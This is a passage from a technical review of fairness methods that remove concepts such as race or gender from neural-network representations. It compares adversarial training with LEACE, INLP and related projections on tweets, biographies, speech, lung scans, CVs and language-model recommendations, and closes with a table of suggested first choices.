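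(AAE score for sad) + 0.8D = (SAE score for sad) + 0.2D.

The SAE score is therefore 0.6D higher for tweets with the same sentiment. The projection has equalized the averages by creating a new difference in how the model scores the two groups. This is another reason to fit projections on balanced data, where both sides would contain 0.5D and the difference would vanish.

Training against a perfect adversary on the skewed data would push the model toward the same overall balance and cause the same problem. At λ = 0.8, training left the model well short of that balance. The gaps began to widen again when Han and colleagues raised λ above about 16, which is consistent with this explanation, though unstable training could also be the cause.

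The skew also explains the gain in accuracy, because race is a shortcut that fails on the balanced test set. When Kuzmin and colleagues tested orthogonal adversaries, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.1% on balanced tweets but fell from 79.1% to 72.4% on imbalanced ones.

Two features of the comparison limit how far it generalizes. Freezing DeepMoji left only two layers in which to remove race, and a linear probe could identify race from DeepMoji's own output 92% of the time. Han and colleagues think hiding race would require adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder itself. The INLP model also used a linear support vector machine as its sentiment classifier, so it differed from the adversarial networks in more than the removal method. Some other post-hoc methods don't share INLP's weakness. In tests by Iskander and colleagues, R-LACE narrowed the gap on tweets to 13.5 points and IGBP narrowed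 it to 9.2, and each lowered accuracy by about one point.

### Orthogonal adversaries against LEACE

Kuzmin and colleagues provide a direct comparison with LEACE, using BERTweet for the tweets and BERT for biographies from two occupations. Each cell gives a fairness score, based on differences in true-positive rates, and then accuracy. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Tweets, imbalanced | Tweets, balanced | Biographies, imbalanced | Biographies, balanced |
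|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.8 / 79.1 | 69.5 / 71.9 | 90.4 / 96.7 | 89.7 / 92.4 |
| One adversary | 73.7 / 72.0 | 83.8 / 74.0 | 97.2 / 94.8 | 97.8 / 91.9 |
| Orthogonal adversaries | 73.4 / 72.4 | 84.7 / 74.1 | 96.4 / 95.0 | 98.0 / 91.9 |
| LEACE on the last hidden layer | 75.8 / 68.3 | 79.7 / 73.6 | 92.8 / 60.5 | 90.6 / 49.9 |
| Selective LEACE | 77.2 / 71.8 | 87.5 / 73.7 | 96.7 / 93.2 | 97.5 / 90.6 |

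When applied to every prediction, LEACE did worse than the adversaries overall, and on the biographies it reduced accuracy to little better than chance. Gender and occupation are closely linked in that dataset, so the drop looks like the nurse and surgeon example on real data. The final layer had also been trained on unprojected activations and was not retrained.

*Selective* LEACE repairs most of the damage. It computes each prediction with and without LEACE and measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p̂), where p is the original probability and p̂ the new one. If the probability of "happy" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.23. If it falls to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002. The method replaces the original prediction with the new one only when the divergence exceeds a threshold, chosen on a small validation set. In this version, LEACE acts on every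 linear layer of the classifier.

Selective LEACE matched the adversaries on tweets and came close on biographies, even though Kuzmin and colleagues fitted it on only 20% of the data. The difference loss gave no clear advantage over a single adversary here, unlike in Han and colleagues' experiment.

### Speech, scans, CVs and recommendations

In speech, the orthogonal adversaries made results worse. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods for recognizing emotions equally well in men and women. They skewed the training data so that one gender supplied 20 times as many examples of each emotion as the other (for example, more men for anger and more women for sadness), but did not skew the test data. The table shows results with WavLM, a pretrained speech network, on podcasts and on recordings of actors. F1 averages the score for each emotion.

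| Method | Podcasts: F1 / true-positive-rate gap / parity gap | Actors: F1 / true-positive-rate gap / parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.43 / 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.28 / 0.10 |
| One adversary | 0.39 / 0.52 / 0.03 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.04 |
| Orthogonal adversaries | 0.41 / 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.05 |
| Extra weight on the rarer gender | 0.37 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.17 / 0.06 |

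The parity gap shrank while the true-positive-rate gap more than doubled, a trade-off to expect from a marginal penalty when emotion and gender are strongly linked in the training data. Lin and colleagues instead suggest that removing gender disturbs the relationships among emotions that occur together. Training may also have removed too much, since the adversarial weight was 3.2, four times Han and colleagues' value. It is unclear how much the adversaries could change, because the paper describes the speech network as frozen but also describes the adversary's loss as updating it. Simple reweighting narrowed both gaps but lowered F1 somewhat on the podcasts.

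Adversarial training can also work on stored representations without changing the network that produced them. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) took 1,408-number vectors of lung scans from 12,498 patients. They trained a linear encoder to compress each vector to 500 numbers and a decoder to reconstruct it, while adversaries predicted age and sex from the compressed version. A linear probe's accuracy in predicting sex fell from 99.4% to 64.7%, and its average error on age rose from 2.7 years to 4.2. Accuracy in predicting cancer within a year stayed at 98.6%, and AUROC, which is more informative when few patients develop cancer, rose slightly. The gap in true-positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.035 to 0.014.

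In another test, Zheng and colleagues corrupted the cancer labels of one sex. When they flipped every male label, the gap between the sexes approached 1 for the original vectors and stayed below 0.05 for the new ones. A model that can't tell the sexes apart can't treat them differently, but its predictions may be equally bad for both, which the gap does not measure. The study used only linear probes, so it does not show how much a neural probe could still recover.

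For CVs, deleting gendered words worked better than an adversary. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys stored the text vectors in advance and trained the adversary on the layers above. To measure fairness, they took the 100 best candidates according to unbiased scores and compared the percentages of men and women among them who also appeared in the model's top 100. Averaged over nine text encoders, the gap between men and women was 54 points with ordinary training, 31 with the adversary, and 16 with gendered words deleted. Combining deletion with the adversary gave an average gap of 19 points; compared with deletion alone, the gap shrank for five encoders and grew for four. The researchers did not probe the layers after adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether less gender information remained there.

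Projection can also fail. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend ten films or books to a user, changing only a sentence such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They measured the cosine distance between the hidden activations for the two prompts, and scored the difference between the ranked lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Then they projected a gender direction out of the five layers most sensitive to it.

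| Model and items | Internal difference, before → after | Difference between lists, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007 → 0.001 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The internal difference shrank every time, but the recommendations became more dependent on gender. The internal result is almost automatic, since the projection removes the direction along which the two prompts differ. The output result is harder to interpret because editing five layers could make the model less stable in general, so that any small change in the prompt produces a different list. Projecting out a random direction, or changing an irrelevant word, would help to distinguish this from an effect specific to gender. The internal measure also depends on the choice of tokens. In another model, Lu and colleagues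 measured differences for gender ranging from 0.00005 to 0.04, depending on which part of the prompt they used.

### Labels, access and cost

Adversarial training requires main-task and concept labels throughout. Projecting the concept out after training requires concept labels for a sample of representations, and main-task labels only if that sample has to be balanced.

The choice between the two approaches often depends on access to the model. Fine-tuning an encoder against an adversary requires its weights, while a projection requires only reading and replacing the activations at one layer. If the vectors are already stored, a projection doesn't require the network at all. The compression method of Zheng and colleagues doesn't need the encoder's weights either, so adversarial methods don't always require retraining the original model.

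Fitting LEACE takes one pass over the sample and some matrix algebra, and applying it takes one extra matrix multiplication. INLP trains a classifier in every round, and IGBP also runs its whole series of networks on each new input. Density matching compares every pair of examples in a batch, and worked best for gender with batches of at least 8,192. Adversarial training takes the most computation beforehand, because it needs several complete runs to choose λ and check stability, but it adds no computation at prediction time.

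LEACE's guarantee is exact for linear predictors on the data used to fit it. The guarantees for adversarial losses assume an ideal adversary, and the guarantee for density matching requires a discrepancy of exactly zero. None of these guarantees ensures equal error rates.

A projection is easy to switch off, which is useful if one application needs the concept and another must not have it. This is a drawback if someone else receives the model, because they can remove the projection and read the original activations. If they receive only the projected vectors, the components along the deleted directions are missing. Adversarial training can't be switched off in this way, so anyone who may need the concept later should keep a copy of the original network.

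LEACE and density matching don't use the main task, so they suit representations with many uses. On word vectors, removing gender with LEACE followed by density matching lowered the correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.70 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 for FaRM and 0.58 for KRaM. Training with an adversarial loss preserves the information that the main task needs, but may discard information that only other tasks need. To counter this, Zheng and colleagues train their compressed vectors so that the originals can be reconstructed from them.

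A middle course is to fine-tune a trained model briefly to close a gap in its decisions between groups. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, propose this for a model that one hospital trains and others adopt, each with its own patients and fairness requirements. Their loss is the difference between the groups' average scores, either for everyone or only for people with the disease. Each hospital needs the model's weights and some labelled local data. The method is not designed to hide the concept in the hidden layers.

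### If the model is trained further

What happens to a projection depends on which layers continue to learn:

- If only the layers after it learn, its output stays the same and so does the linear guarantee at that layer. The later layers may learn to use nonlinear traces of the concept.
- If the layers before it learn, the guarantee no longer holds. An orthogonal projection keeps the deleted direction empty, but the encoder can write the concept along another one, as happened with fixed concept vectors in Fel and colleagues' bird experiment.
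- If engineers have merged the projection into the next layer's weights to save a multiplication, even the deleted direction can return. The activations still contain the concept, and the first update can give it a nonzero weight again.

Adversarial removal is no more durable than projection. Once the adversary is gone, the loss no longer penalizes the encoder for representing the concept, and the concept tends to return if it helps with the new task. Any further training makes it necessary to repeat the tests, recompute the projection or put the adversary back.

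### Combining the two

LEACE followed by nonlinear removal is the combination with the best evidence. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the concept was harder to recover when LEACE came first, for any given number of directions kept. FaRM and KRaM gained nothing from adding LEACE, because they already removed the linear signal.

Adversarial training followed by LEACE is a natural combination, but these studies did not try it. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the adversaries made the decisions fairer but left a strong linear signal in the hidden layer, which LEACE can remove. The projection should come after the encoder is fully trained, since further training would undo it. It would be wise to fit the projection on data that balance the concept within each main-task label, then retrain the output layer on the projected activations. The decisions need testing again afterwards, because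 the recommendation study suggests that the projection could undo the adversaries' improvement.

Scrubbing can come before either approach, but the CV results show that adding a second method can hurt as well as help, so results should be compared with and without each added method.

### Which method to use

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are available, and the aim is equal error rates | Reweighted or balanced training, then a moderate adversary for comparison | Adversaries cut the gap from 31.8 to 8.4 points in Han and colleagues, but raised it from 0.19 to 0.52 in Lin and colleagues, where reweighting worked |
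| The model can't be retrained, and only its decisions matter | Selective LEACE | Close to adversarial training on four test sets in Kuzmin and colleagues; one study, text only |
| Others will receive the representation, and privacy matters | LEACE followed by nonlinear removal, tested with strong probes | Gender probe near chance in Saillenfest and Lemberger, with a 26-point loss of occupation accuracy; linear projections left over 92% on word vectors in Iskander and colleagues |
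| Only stored vectors are available, and a few known tasks matter | IGBP, or adversarial compression | Tweet gap down from 30.2 to 9.2 points in Iskander and colleagues; smaller sex gap in Zheng and colleagues, who used only linear probes |
| The concept closely predicts the main-task label | A class-conditional loss, or a projection fitted on balanced data | LEACE cut accuracy from 96.7% to 60.5% on two occupations in Kuzmin and colleagues; the remedy rests mainly on theory |
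| The input names the concept openly | Scrubbing first, then a test of whether an adversary adds anything | Average gap of 16 points with scrubbing and 31 with an adversary in Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys; synthetic CVs |
| A language model produces lists or free text | No projection without a test of the outputs | List differences rose in all three measured cases in Lu and colleagues; cause unknown |
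| Several sites need different fairness criteria | Brief local fine-tuning on the decision gap | The setting that Marcinkevičs and colleagues designed their method for; no protection for hidden layers |
| The model will be trained further | Either approach, with removal and testing repeated afterwards | The reasoning above, and earlier experiments in which concepts returned |
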